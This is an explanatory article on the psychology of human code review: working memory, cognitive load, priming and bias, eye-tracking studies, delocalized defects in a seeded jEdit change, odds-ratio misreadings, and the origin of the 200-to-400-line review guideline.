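# Cognitive load, anchoring and the order of attention in code review

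## What a code reviewer does and the terms used to study it

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. Reviewers look for defects and for code that will be hard to maintain, and teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code. Most of the work is reading, and reviewers often have to keep several things in mind at once. Software engineering researchers have therefore borrowed ideas about memory, attention and bias from psychology to explain why reviewers find some bugs and miss others. Their evidence comes from controlled experiments and from project records on platforms such as GitHub.

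### One small pull request

jEdit is an open-source text editor with a built-in file browser, and one small change to it lets users rearrange the browser's columns. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, planted three bugs in this change and gave it to developers to review. Suppose it arrives on GitHub as a pull request, which is a code change that its author submits for review and merging.

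The reviewer first reads the description, a single line about rearranging columns. The list below it contains the two changed files, VFSDirectoryEntryTable.java and VFSDirectoryEntryTableModel.java, which GitHub and most similar tools sort alphabetically. Each file opens as a diff, which shows the added, removed and altered lines with a little unchanged code around them. The common two-pane layout shows the old version on the left and the new one on the right.

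In the first file, one edit turns on column reordering. Another calls a method named columnMoved and passes it the column's new position followed by its old one, which looks fine. The method itself is in the second file, and it takes the old position first. To notice that the arguments are swapped, the reviewer has to remember the call while reading the method, or scroll back to it. The other two bugs are off-by-one errors in the method's range checks, which a reviewer can spot without looking anywhere else.

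Researchers use the term "change part" for each connected piece of a change, such as the edited lines of one method. This pull request has three change parts. The swapped arguments are a delocalized defect, one that is impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several places in the code.

A reviewer who finds a bug clicks on the line and writes a comment. The reviewer can also comment on the pull request as a whole. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises going through one file at a time and marking each as viewed, which collapses the file and advances a progress bar. The reviewer then chooses to approve, comment or request changes, the three options listed in *Reviewing pull-requests*, a Carpentries lesson for project maintainers. If the reviewer requests changes, the author edits the code and answers the comments, and the process repeats until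 the reviewer approves and someone merges the result. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, describes much the same process in six steps.

Code review was more formal in the 1970s. The method of code inspection that Michael Fagan described in 1976 followed strict rules, and inspectors typically met to go through the code together, often with a checklist. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, describe today's practice as flexible, asynchronous and tool-based, with frequent reviews of small changes. Baum and colleagues call it change-based review because the change sets the scope. The reviewer now mostly reads alone and sees fragments of a program. A tool's default layout guides some choices that an inspection team's rules once governed, including what to read first.

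### Memory and load

Working memory holds information while a person is processing it. Readers use it to work out which earlier word a pronoun refers to, and the jEdit reviewer needs it to remember the order of two arguments from one file to the next. It holds only a limited number of items, but experience helps people hold more information by grouping several items into one, which psychologists call chunking. A practised Java programmer may remember "the usual event handler" where a beginner has to remember six separate lines.

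Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. It depends on the person as well as the task. With the same effort, an older student can add longer numbers in their head than a young child. Cognitive load theory, which psychologists developed to study learning, divides the load into three kinds.

Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, mainly from how many elements a person must consider together. To check the call to columnMoved, the reviewer must keep the order of the arguments, the order of the parameters and the meaning of each in mind at once. Extraneous load comes from handling information that doesn't help with the task. Searching for a method's definition, scrolling past an unrelated renaming and puzzling over a vague description all add to it. Germane load is the effort that goes into solving the problem, such as working out what happens to the list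 of columns when one of them moves. A reviewer who skims makes little of this effort and will probably miss the swapped arguments. It is therefore better to reduce extraneous load than load in general, because that leaves more capacity for thinking about the code.

Cognitive load is easier to define than to measure. In their experiment on working memory, Baum and colleagues compared small and large changes, assuming that a change about ten times the size would impose more load, without measuring the load itself. Other researchers have asked reviewers to rate their load on a questionnaire after each task. Neither approach separates the three kinds of load, so attributing a result to extraneous load in particular is usually an interpretation.

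### Priming and three biases

Four more terms come from the psychology of judgement, and people who write about code review often blur them.

Priming is the effect of what a person has just seen on what they notice next. If the jEdit pull request already has a comment about one faulty range check, the next reviewer may spot the other faulty check sooner. Priming can help a review as well as harm it.

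Availability bias is the error of giving too much weight to what comes easily to mind. A reviewer who spent last week fixing a crash caused by a null value may overestimate the chance of another and look for little else. Priming can cause this bias. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, borrowed a psychological test that distinguishes the two. Participants watch a series of words flash past that all contain the letter T, then judge whether more English words contain T or some other letter. The words they saw are the prime, and an inflated estimate for T would show the bias.

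Anchoring means forming a first judgement and then adjusting it too little in response to new information. For example, the reviewer might take the jEdit change for a harmless interface tweak, then find the swapped arguments, and still only glance at the rest before approving it. To test for anchoring, an experimenter has to know what the first judgement was and how far it moved. Showing one group of reviewers an earlier comment and then counting the bugs they find is a test of priming, because the experimenter cannot tell from the count alone whether anyone formed a judgement and failed to revise it.

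Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence that agrees with what one already believes. In the jEdit change, a reviewer who believes that the code works might mentally test one case, moving a column one place to the right. The result is correct despite the swapped arguments, because exchanging two neighbours gives the same result in either direction. Only a move of two or more places exposes the bug, and a reviewer who is satisfied with the first case never tries one. Positive test bias is the narrower term for the habit of checking mostly cases in which the code should work.

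### How researchers measure a review

Most of the experiments rely on seeded defects, which are bugs that the experimenters put into the code. Nobody knows how many bugs ordinary code contains, so researchers can't calculate what share of them a reviewer found. The experimenters assign participants at random to versions of the task that differ in one respect. In *First Come First Served*, for example, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) wrote a five-file change with one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last, and swapped the two files for roughly half of the participants. They did not tell participants about the bugs beforehand. Random assignment leaves it to chance which group gets the more skilled or more tired reviewers. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would readily produce, the position of the file is the likely cause.

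To score a review, the researchers read every remark and count a defect as found when a remark is in the right place and would alert the code's author to it. Review effectiveness is the share of the defects in the code that a reviewer finds, and review efficiency is the number of defects found per hour. A group can do better on one measure and worse on the other, so which group reviewed better can depend on whether finding more defects or saving time matters more. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, developers who took part in a quiet room at their company found 43% of the defects, at 8.8 an hour, while those who took part online found 36%, at 10.4 an hour.

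Project histories contain far more reviews than any experiment, but they do not list the bugs present or show what a reviewer looked at. Researchers usually use the number of comments on a file as a substitute measure of attention. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work on file order does this, and Fregnan and colleagues did so for 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. After they excluded comments from bots, only 26,685 of the pull requests, about 12%, had any review comments. Comment counts are hard to interpret. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) points out that a file may have no comments because it is correct, because someone read it and said nothing, or because everyone overlooked it. A file with many comments may simply be controversial or badly written.

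Comments also vary in usefulness. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study that classed about 44% of them as not useful. Fregnan and colleagues had a somewhat better measure in their experiment, which was how long each file was visible on a participant's screen, though a reviewer may be thinking about a different file from the one on the screen.

### Reading an odds ratio

Many of these researchers report their results as odds ratios, which readers, including other researchers, often mistake for other measures. As an invented example, suppose 200 developers review a change with one seeded defect. Half of them see the faulty file first and half see it last.

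| Position of the faulty file | Found the bug | Missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Last | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The probability of finding the bug is 80% in the group that sees the file first and 50% in the group that sees it last, so reviewers are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely to find the bug when the file comes first. The odds, which are successes divided by failures, are 80 / 20 = 4 when the file comes first and 50 / 50 = 1 when it comes last. This gives an odds ratio of 4, which does not mean that reviewers are four times as likely to find the bug. Putting the file last instead of first lowers the odds by 75% and the probability by 37.5%.

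The two ratios nearly agree when the outcome is rare. If 2 in 100 reviewers find a bug in one group and 1 in 100 in the other, both ratios are close to 2. But experimenters choose seeded defects that are neither too easy nor too hard to find, and often about half of the participants find them. At such rates, the two ratios differ greatly.

Published papers contain this mistake. Spadini and colleagues obtained an odds ratio of 12.19 for one bug and wrote that one group was 12 times more likely to find it. The bug was found by 13 of 21 reviewers (62%) in the first group and 2 of 17 (12%) in the second, which makes the first group about five times as likely to find it. Fregnan and colleagues correctly reported that the odds of finding one of their bugs were 64% lower when its file came last. Rahman and colleagues restated this as reviewers being 64% more likely to detect the bug in the first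 file. The counts were 34 of 56 with the file first and 18 of 50 with it last, a 69% increase in probability, so the restated figure is close to correct only by coincidence.

Odds ratios are also unstable when groups are small. If 4 of the 17 reviewers in the comparison by Spadini and colleagues had found the bug instead of 2, the odds ratio would have dropped from 12.19 to about 5.3. Their interval around the estimate runs from roughly 2 to 68. There is likely some effect, but 12 is an unreliable estimate of its size.

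### Limits that most of the experiments share

Experimenters nearly always give participants code they have never seen, because it is hard to find a code base that many developers know equally well. Baum and colleagues used jEdit and removed its name, Spadini and colleagues took exercises from websites that teach Java, and Fregnan and colleagues wrote their change from scratch. At work, reviewers usually know the surrounding program and can chunk much of what they read. Effects that depend on load may therefore be larger in experiments than in daily practice, though nobody has established by how much.

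The code is also unusually bad. The small jEdit change has 3 defects in 31 displayed lines, and the two larger changes in the same experiment have 9 in 490 and 10 in 233. One participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". A reviewer who has found three bugs in ten minutes has more reason to keep looking than one who is reading the fifth sound pull request of the day. Detection rates from experiments are therefore a poor guide to detection rates at work. Comparisons between groups should be more reliable, because both groups face the same odd conditions.

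Most participants are volunteers recruited through social media, web forums and professional contacts, and many do not finish. Fregnan and colleagues got usable data from 106 of the 372 people who opened their experiment, and Spadini and colleagues from 85 of 243. Those who gave up on Baum and colleagues' larger reviews had, on average, less review practice and had done worse on the warm-up task, so the people who remained were better reviewers on average than the people who started. Baum and colleagues expect that a more representative sample would show stronger effects, which is plausible for effects of overload but is a guess.

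Finally, participants work alone. They cannot ask the author why the arguments come in that order or see what a colleague thinks. In two of the three experiments, the instructions were to ignore design and maintainability problems, which take up much of ordinary review.

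## How reviewers move through code: eye tracking and observation

Defect counts measure how well reviewers did, but not how they read the code. To study how they read, some researchers record eye movements in a laboratory, usually while people read one very short program. Others watch experienced developers review real changes and ask them to think aloud.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker is a camera that estimates, many times a second, where on the screen a person is looking. When people read, their eyes rest on one spot for a moment, called a fixation, and then jump to another, in a movement called a saccade. Researchers also count regressions, which are movements back to code the person has already passed, and measure dwell time, which is the total time a person spends looking at a line. Many trackers also record pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort but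 also changes with the brightness of the screen.

Figures from different eye-tracking laboratories are hard to compare because researchers define a fixation differently. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues (2006), in *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within a circle 30 pixels wide for more than 50 milliseconds. Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*, complain that the field has no consistent definitions. Some recordings also fail. Uwano and colleagues discarded 3 of their 30, and Hauser and colleagues lost 6 of their 40 participants to calibration problems and missing data.

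It is harder to infer what reviewers are thinking from where they look. Researchers assume that people are mostly thinking about whatever they are looking at, and *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026) treats more fixations as a sign of more attention and longer processing. But a reviewer of the jEdit change who looks at the parameters of columnMoved for a long time may be comparing them with the call, struggling with an unfamiliar method or thinking about something unrelated. A regression to the call would be better evidence of a comparison. Eye tracking gives stronger evidence of what people skip, since a reviewer who never looked at the call can hardly have checked its arguments.

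### The first scan of the code

Uwano and colleagues studied eye movements because individual reviewers differ so much. In an earlier comparison of two reading methods, results varied more among people using the same method than between the methods. In their own experiment, they asked five graduate students to review six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program contained one logical bug, such as a loop that stopped one number too early, and the students knew there was exactly one. An experimenter explained what the program should do, and the student then had five minutes to find the bug.

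The students tended to read the whole program quickly from top to bottom before concentrating on a few parts. They looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. Uwano and colleagues called this first reading the scan, and measured it as the time until a reviewer had looked at 80% of the non-blank lines. Students who scanned quickly tended to take longer to find the bug, up to 2.5 times the average when the scan took less than 0.8 times the average. When the scan took longer than that, students found the bug faster than average. Uwano and colleagues suggest that a careful reader notices several suspicious lines to return to, while a hasty one gets stuck on harmless lines.

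The evidence is thin because five people produced all 27 usable reviews and the claim rests on a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. The figure of 2.5 is the worst case. Davila and Nunes describe the participants as professionals, which makes the result sound closer to industrial practice than it is. A journal version, *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer's Performance in Software Review*, also covers 30 reviews of six programs by five people, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

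Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012), in *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*, repeated the experiment and, according to di Biase and colleagues (2019) in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, also found that participants who scanned for longer found the bug sooner. This makes the association more credible, but it remains unclear whether slowing down would help a hasty reviewer. Uwano and colleagues did not assign scan times, and better programmers may both scan more carefully and find bugs faster. Their experiment also measured how quickly students found a bug that they knew was there and kept looking for, so the result is weak evidence of whether a reviewer at work, who doesn't know whether there is a bug, would notice it at all.

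Hauser and colleagues looked for the same sequence with more people. They borrowed their theory from radiology, where several models say that experts take in an X-ray at a glance, notice anything unusual and then inspect those places closely. Their participants reviewed eight C++ examples of at most 50 lines, two of them correct. The 18 novices had less than five years of programming experience, while the 16 "experts" had five years or more and included doctoral students. Hauser and colleagues divided each participant's time into thirds and compared them. The medians for the faulty lines were as follows.

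| Measure | Group | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to faulty lines | Experts | 3.5 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Visits to faulty lines | Novices | 4 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Seconds on faulty lines | Experts | 3.0 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Seconds on faulty lines | Novices | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The experts' increase from the first to the middle third was statistically significant on both measures, and none of the novices' changes were. This fits experts scanning the code first and then looking more closely, although Hauser and colleagues did not directly test whether the two groups differed.

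Their own argument for phases relies mainly on two other measures, and these are hard to accept. The median fixation rate falls by 80% from the first third to the last, but the median number of fixations falls by only 13%, even though the periods are equally long. The median number of saccades, the jumps between fixations, rises almost eightfold, although the two counts should be similar. The researchers may not have calculated some of these figures the way they describe.

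### What draws the gaze

People jump around more when reading code than when reading prose. In the experiment by Uwano and colleagues, students meeting a variable for the first time looked straight back at the line that declared it for 51.8% of the variables, presumably to check the type. They also looked back to the line that had last used a variable, apparently to recall or recalculate its value. Both habits look like ways of refreshing working memory, but neither correlated significantly with performance. The students also took different routes through the code. One located the headers of both functions before reading either function, and another scanned the program twice and then stayed on a while loop.

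The recordings also helped participants remember what they had been thinking. When the researchers showed them only the code, most described a general approach, such as reading the main function first. When the researchers replayed the eye movements, the answers became specific, for example that the reviewer had not checked a loop's condition, or that an input step had seemed correct because it was written in a typical way. *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment with twenty programmers in which Jbara and colleagues similarly found that people skim code that repeats a familiar pattern. Skimming saves time, but it makes a bug in a later copy of the pattern easier to miss.

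In *Eye movements in code review* (2018), Andrew Begel and Hana Vrzakova worked backward from review comments to the eye movements that led up to them. According to Davila and Nunes, Begel and Vrzakova sorted the code elements that may trigger a comment into five kinds. Hauser and colleagues report that the two also found recurring patterns of eye movement, which they linked to different reading strategies. The method can show what a reviewer looked at before raising a problem, but it is less informative about missed defects because they leave no comment to work back from.

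What people look at also depends on their task. Peterson, Abid, Bryant and colleagues (2019), in *Factors influencing dwell time during source code reading*, studied how long five experts and thirteen novices looked at different kinds of code element in large Java projects. The participants were summarising methods rather than looking for bugs. Someone writing a summary can learn a lot from a method's name and signature, whereas a reviewer needs to check whether the body does what the name describes.

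*What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* describes a replication in which more experienced programmers read code less linearly than novices, which agrees with earlier work. This finding concerns the order of lines within a piece of code, so experienced reviewers may still take files in the order a tool lists them, even if they jump around inside each one.

### Watching real reviews

Most gaze studies of code review used single short programs, so they provide very little evidence about how reviewers move between files. One reason for using short programs is that scrolling makes it harder to match a gaze position to a line of code. Hauser and colleagues kept their examples to one screen to avoid this problem. Their participants and those of Uwano and colleagues read a complete small program rather than a change. Nobody in these experiments had to choose which file to open first or remember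 a call from one file while reading another.

There are exceptions. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) describes review tasks in which 37 participants could scroll, switch files and edit code while a tracker followed their eyes. In *Human Attention During Localization* (2025), programmers spent up to two hours in large C programs, but they were tracing reported memory bugs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) applies eye tracking to code labelled as written by a language model. But the best evidence of how people handle large changes in their own projects comes from observation.

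In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own queues. The changes ranged from 2 lines to 34,520, though an automatically generated file inflated the largest. Reviewers began by building context in 23 of the reviews. They used the title and description in 21 reviews and the issue tracker in 11, and they had to consult other pull requests in a fifth of the reviews.

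The reviewers then mostly read changes of up to about 6 files and 176 lines straight through. For larger changes, they often sorted the code by difficulty. Some began with the easy parts, such as renamings and generated files, to get them out of the way. Others started from what they considered the core of the change and followed the data or the flow of execution outwards. Some reviewers also divided the change into chunks, for instance by commit, functional area or earlier comments that the code's author had to address. Reading in chunks makes it easier to lose sight of the whole, and in two of the reviews the reviewer finished by reading the entire change straight through to check for consistency.

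Reviewers also limited how much they tried to understand. Some reviews were complete, but others covered only certain aspects or sections, and some were shallow. One reviewer explained a partial review by saying "it is impossible to fit [it] into my head". Another said that for a really big pull request they trust the automated tests. Approvals can therefore follow very different amounts of reading, and a colleague who later sees only the approval cannot tell which parts the reviewer skipped.

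Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues turned these observations into the Code Review Comprehension Model, which extends a model of program understanding that Stanley Letovsky published in 1987. In both models, a person combines existing knowledge with information from the code and its surroundings to build a mental model with three layers. For the jEdit change, the specification is that users can rearrange the columns, the implementation is what columnMoved does to the list, and the annotation links each goal to the code that fulfils it. The newer model adds that reviewers also imagine the solution they expect, and sometimes an ideal one, and judge the actual code against these. One reviewer approved a change because it was "pretty much what I expected to see". Expectations make reviewing faster, and agreeing on a solution with the author beforehand makes them more accurate, but code can match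 an expected design and still contain a bug.

Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, cover more of the review task than comprehension. They observed ten participants in 34 reviews at a multinational software company and analysed the questions that came up, assuming that a question reveals what the reviewer is trying to do. In their model, a reviewer first gets oriented by establishing the context and the reason for the change. In the analytical phase that follows, the reviewer repeatedly tries to understand a part, assesses it and decides what to do next, which may be to write a comment, look for more information, run the code or vote on the change.

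They compare this with recognition-primed decision-making, Gary Klein's theory, developed from research on fire and military commanders. These commanders recognise a situation as similar to one they know, imagine how a typical response would play out, and take the first one that seems likely to work. They rarely weigh up a list of options. A reviewer of the jEdit change might likewise recognise an ordinary event handler, imagine the one-place move that hides the swapped arguments, and approve. The comparison is plausible, but it is based on interpreting transcripts, not on an experiment that could have proved the theory wrong.

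In both models, as in the eye-tracking studies, reviewers start with an overview, but these overviews are too different to count as evidence for a single finding. The scan that Uwano and colleagues measured consists of looking at nearly every line of a tiny program after someone has explained its purpose. The professionals got their overview largely from titles, descriptions and issues, often before reading any code. Neither kind of study has shown that it helps to skim all 36 files of a large pull request.

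The observational studies also have limits. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues chose reviewers who had long experience or whom others recommended as great, and novices may work differently. One participant admitted they were perhaps more thorough than usual because someone was watching. More importantly, participants reviewed real changes without seeded defects, so the studies can describe the strategies of respected reviewers but cannot show which strategy finds the most bugs.

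### Predicting the quality of a review

If eye tracking can distinguish careful reviews from careless ones, a tool might be able to flag the careless ones and suggest a second reviewer. Hijazi and colleagues built a prototype of such a tool, called iReview. According to Kuang and colleagues, it predicts the quality of a review from the programmer's gaze and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats). Davila and Nunes mention an experiment that found distinct neural representations for reviewing code, understanding code and reviewing English prose, but this doesn't show that brain activity can distinguish a good review from a bad one.

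A gaze-based predictor of review quality ought to do better than information that is much easier to collect. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, years of programming experience correlated with error detection at 0.62 among 34 people. Gaze also varies with experience, so a system that learns from gaze might succeed mostly by recognising experienced programmers, which a one-line questionnaire could do. To show that the system measures the quality of a particular review, researchers would have to compare good and bad reviews by the same person.

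Some of the most promising measures are also limited to the laboratory. Hauser and colleagues could count visits to faulty lines because they had written the faults. In reviews at work, the faulty lines aren't known in advance, so a tool couldn't count visits to them. It could still measure the length of the first scan, but the evidence for that measure comes from programs of about twenty lines, and a reviewer who deliberately leaves part of a large change to a colleague would never complete a scan.

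### Tools that respond to gaze

Other researchers use gaze to help the reviewer directly. Cheng and colleagues showed reviewers where others were looking by highlighting lines and drawing links between related passages. Kuang and colleagues report that the display made reviewing more efficient in their experiment, which had 39 participants and six small single-file programs. Saranpää, Apell Skjutar and colleagues (2023) built *GANDER*, a platform that responds to the reviewer's own gaze. Their trial assistant highlighted related names in the code as the person read. The seven people who tried it found it overwhelming and missed having explicit actions to control it. Gaze input has long had this problem, because people look at many things without wanting anything to happen.

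*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to record which lines of code a developer has looked at and for how long. The record provides context for an AI assistant, but the user decides when to send a question. The prototype can also fade code that the developer has already viewed, or turn viewed passages into the steps of a review. In principle, such a record could be more informative than GitHub's "viewed" mark, which a reviewer can set without reading the file. But Albarazi and colleagues have not yet tested how reliably the webcam identifies the right line during normal reading, and they caution that looking at code is not evidence of understanding it.

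Kuang and colleagues built GazePrinter to work across files. They recorded the eye movements of experts in two medium-sized Java codebases and showed them as visual cues to novices who were new to the code. In an experiment with 40 novices, those who saw the cues read the files in a significantly different order from the control group, closer to the experts' order. There were also signs that they needed less time and experienced less cognitive load. The tasks involved understanding and editing code, so the experiment does not show whether following an expert's path would help reviewers find more defects.

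## Working memory, change size and defects spread over several places

To notice the swapped arguments in the jEdit change, a reviewer has to combine information from two files. The best experimental evidence that reviewers do worse on large changes comes from the same kind of bug.

### The swapped arguments, step by step

The call to columnMoved passes a column's new position before its old one, but the method takes them in the reverse order. Its parameters are "from" and "to", and it removes the entry at "from" in a list of columns and reinserts it at "to".

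Suppose the columns are A, B, C and D, and the user drags A from position 1 to position 3, so the screen shows B, C, A, D. With the arguments in the right order, the method removes A and reinserts it in third place, and the list matches the screen. If the arguments are swapped, it removes C and puts it in first place, so the list becomes C, A, B, D.

The compiler accepts the call because both positions are integers. Neither piece of code looks wrong by itself, since some programmers put the destination first and others the origin. A good memory makes it easier to hold the order of the arguments from one file to the next, but the reviewer still has to think to compare the order in the two files.

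This is an easy example because, in the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the review tool displayed the method directly above the call and the whole change was short. In a large change, the two places may be hundreds of lines apart. The researchers classed each defect only as delocalized or not, so their results don't show how much the distance matters.

### Where the idea came from

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood introduced the idea of delocalisation to code inspection in their 2000 paper, *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*. They adapted it from research on how people understand programs, where a "delocalized plan" is a single intention implemented in scattered pieces of code. Object-oriented programs have many of these because they divide work among small methods in different classes and let one class inherit behaviour from another.

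The evidence came from an experiment in which 47 computer science students inspected code containing 20 defects, with no prescribed method. Eight of the defects were each found by half of the students or fewer, and six of these eight were delocalized. Only three of the twelve easier defects were. Two of the delocalized defects were missed by every student, but another was found by all of them. The researchers arrived at the category after seeing which defects were hard to find, so this experiment suggested that delocalized defects are harder but did not test it. They then gave 64 other students code seeded with equal numbers of delocalized and other defects, and the delocalized ones were again harder to find.

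The pattern was weaker in a later experiment with 69 students, where the delocalized defects ranged from easy to hard. Each student used one of three reading techniques, which may have helped with these defects, or the defects may have been easier. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, recommended that teams combine at least two techniques. Delocalized defects seem harder to find on average, but whether a particular defect is delocalized is a poor predictor of how many people will miss it. These experiments also did not show whether memory was the reason for the difficulty.

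### Memory span and the defects reviewers found

Baum and colleagues tested this by measuring reviewers' memory. Of the 50 developers who completed their experiment, 46 were professionals, and 45 agreed to take a memory test at the end. They saw letters one at a time, solved a small sum between letters, and then had to recall the whole sequence. Each sequence had three to seven letters, and each correct letter earned one point, out of a possible 50.

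Before the test, everyone reviewed the small jEdit change and then two larger ones in random order. Change A (490 lines) moved file operations to a new programming interface for background tasks. Change B (233 lines) let users combine two search options and had more complicated logic. Participants had no time limit. The researchers also varied the order in which the tool showed the parts of the larger changes, to test a separate theory about reading order.

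They used Kendall's tau to compare memory scores with defects found. Tau is a correlation that runs from -1 to 1 and depends only on how people rank. Without ties, a tau of 0.24 means that in 62% of all pairs of participants, the person with the higher score on one measure also has the higher score on the other. With no relationship, the figure would be 50%.

| Characteristic of the reviewer | Correlation with delocalized defects found | Correlation with other defects found |
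|---|---|---|
| Memory span | 0.24 | -0.01 |
| Total review time | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Current review practice | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Professional experience | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Memory span was related to finding delocalized defects but not other defects, as one would expect if reviewers need memory mainly to combine information from different places. But the evidence is modest. The p-value was 0.019, against a threshold of 0.025 after correction for testing two hypotheses. The researchers had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value and put it above the threshold. The three changes also had only six delocalized defects in total, so a single lucky find could move a participant well up the ranking.

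Baum and colleagues suggest, based on their scatter plot, that a high memory span may be necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized defects. It is hard to establish that it is necessary with this sample, because half of the participants scored 45 or more out of 50 on the memory test. Few people had low scores, and the test could not separate the best from the very good.

Review time had a stronger association with success than memory score did. In the researchers' statistical model for delocalized defects, ten extra points on the memory test went with about 0.87 more defects found, as did forty extra minutes of reviewing. For all defects together, time was the only factor the selection procedure kept, at about one more defect for every 15 minutes. But the researchers did not assign review times, so the extra time may not be what led reviewers to find more defects. Motivated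 reviewers may take longer and look harder, and reviewers who find more defects need more time to write them up.

Baum and colleagues suggest that teams could assign changes with more potential for delocalized defects to reviewers with a higher memory span, which takes about ten minutes to measure. That seems premature given the size of the correlation, and they treated the score as sensitive personal data. Their conclusion that people with average memory spans can still review well has better support.

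### The same kind of bug in small and large changes

Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones. They found 15.7 defects per hour in the small change and 9.5 in the larger ones. These averages depend heavily on which bugs the researchers planted, so the researchers also made a narrower comparison, using two argument swaps in change A that were similar to the one in the small change.

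| Swapped arguments | Reviewers who found them |
|---|---|
| Small change | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Change A as the first large review, swap 1 | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Change A as the first large review, swap 2 | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change A as the second large review, swap 1 | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Change A as the second large review, swap 2 | 8 of 25 (32%) |

Everyone reviewed both changes, so differences in skill between groups cannot explain the gap. Among the 25 people who had change A as their first large review, ten found the swap in the small change but missed swap 1 in the large one, and nobody did the reverse. All four comparisons showed large, statistically significant differences.

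This evidence is weak because only one small change and one large change contained swaps, and a swap can be much easier to see in one piece of code than in another. In the small change, the words "to" and "from" appear in both the call and the method, which makes the two easy to compare. To isolate the effect of size, experimenters would have to put the same call and method into a short change for some reviewers and a long one for others.

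Baum and colleagues cite a study of industrial design inspections by Raz and Yaung, which also found that teams were more effective with smaller workloads. They cite work by Rigby and others on open-source projects, in which reviewers found more defects in larger changes. The second finding is consistent with the experiment, because a larger change usually contains more defects, and reviewers can find more of them while missing a greater share.

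### Overload or less effort

The usual explanation is that a large change overloads working memory. Baum and colleagues designed their experiment around this idea but don't claim to have confirmed it. They didn't measure cognitive load during the reviews. If overload were the cause, the performance of people with a low memory span should have dropped more between the small change and the large ones, and the researchers found no significant sign of that. With 45 people and a test on which many scored near the top, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

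Alternatively, reviewers may put less effort into each part of a large change. The average times fit this well. Participants spent 8.5 minutes on the small change, or about 16 seconds per displayed line. They spent about 7 seconds per line on change B and 3 on change A, although much of change A was code that had only moved. A reviewer who gives each line less attention will probably miss more defects, whether or not their working memory is full.

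The comparison is harder still because the small review always came first, as a warm-up. Participants were least tired then, which would exaggerate the effect of size, but they were also new to the code and the tool, which would partly mask that effect. The two large reviews came in random order, and their results give some idea of how much a long session matters.

| Average per participant | First large review | Second large review |
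|---|---|---|
| Time | 30.0 minutes | 20.7 minutes |
| All defects found | 3.68 | 2.98 |
| Delocalized defects found | 0.66 | 0.68 |

People spent almost a third less time on the second large review and found fewer defects. The whole decline was in defects that a reviewer can spot in one place. If fatigue had caused it by reducing working memory, detection of delocalized defects should have fallen most. Participants may just have wanted to finish. The drop in time was smaller among those who took part at their company, where there were signs of higher motivation as well as less fatigue. The number of defects people found had almost no correlation with how many hours they had already worked that day or how fit they said they felt.

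Calculated from the averages, defects found per hour rose from about 7.4 to 8.6 in the second large review. Baum and colleagues raise the possibility that more superficial reviewing is more efficient. Reviewers who stop early find the easy bugs and skip the slow search for hard ones, so their hourly rate is high even though they miss more bugs.

Overload and reduced effort need different remedies. If memory is the limit, a tool could help by displaying a call next to the method it calls. If effort is the limit, the reviewer needs more time or a stronger reason to use it, and a better display may only help them finish sooner. A team cannot learn from the experiment which of these problems it has.

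### Where the "200 to 400 lines" rule comes from

Many guides tell developers to keep a review below 200 to 400 lines. The figure comes from a case study at Cisco, which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers on a conferencing product reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews, an average of 1,280 lines per review. Jason Cohen, who conducted the study, also founded Smart Bear, the company that sells the review tool Cisco used (StickyMinds author profile, *Jason Cohen*). His commercial interest is a reason for caution, but the way the study measured effectiveness is a larger problem.

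The Cisco code had no seeded defects, so the study used defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, instead of the share of defects found. Density was highest in reviews of fewer than 200 lines and fell in larger ones. The summary's interpretation is that reviewers became less effective beyond that size.

A graph of defect density against change size tends to slope downwards anyway, because the number of lines is on one axis and in the denominator of the other. One defect found in a 20-line change is a density of 50 per thousand lines. A reviewer would have to find 50 defects in a 1,000-line change to match that. Small changes can therefore have very high densities or densities of zero, while large ones rarely have high densities. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for instance because they include moved or generated code. The graph doesn't show how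 much of the slope is due to this and how much to reviewers overlooking defects.

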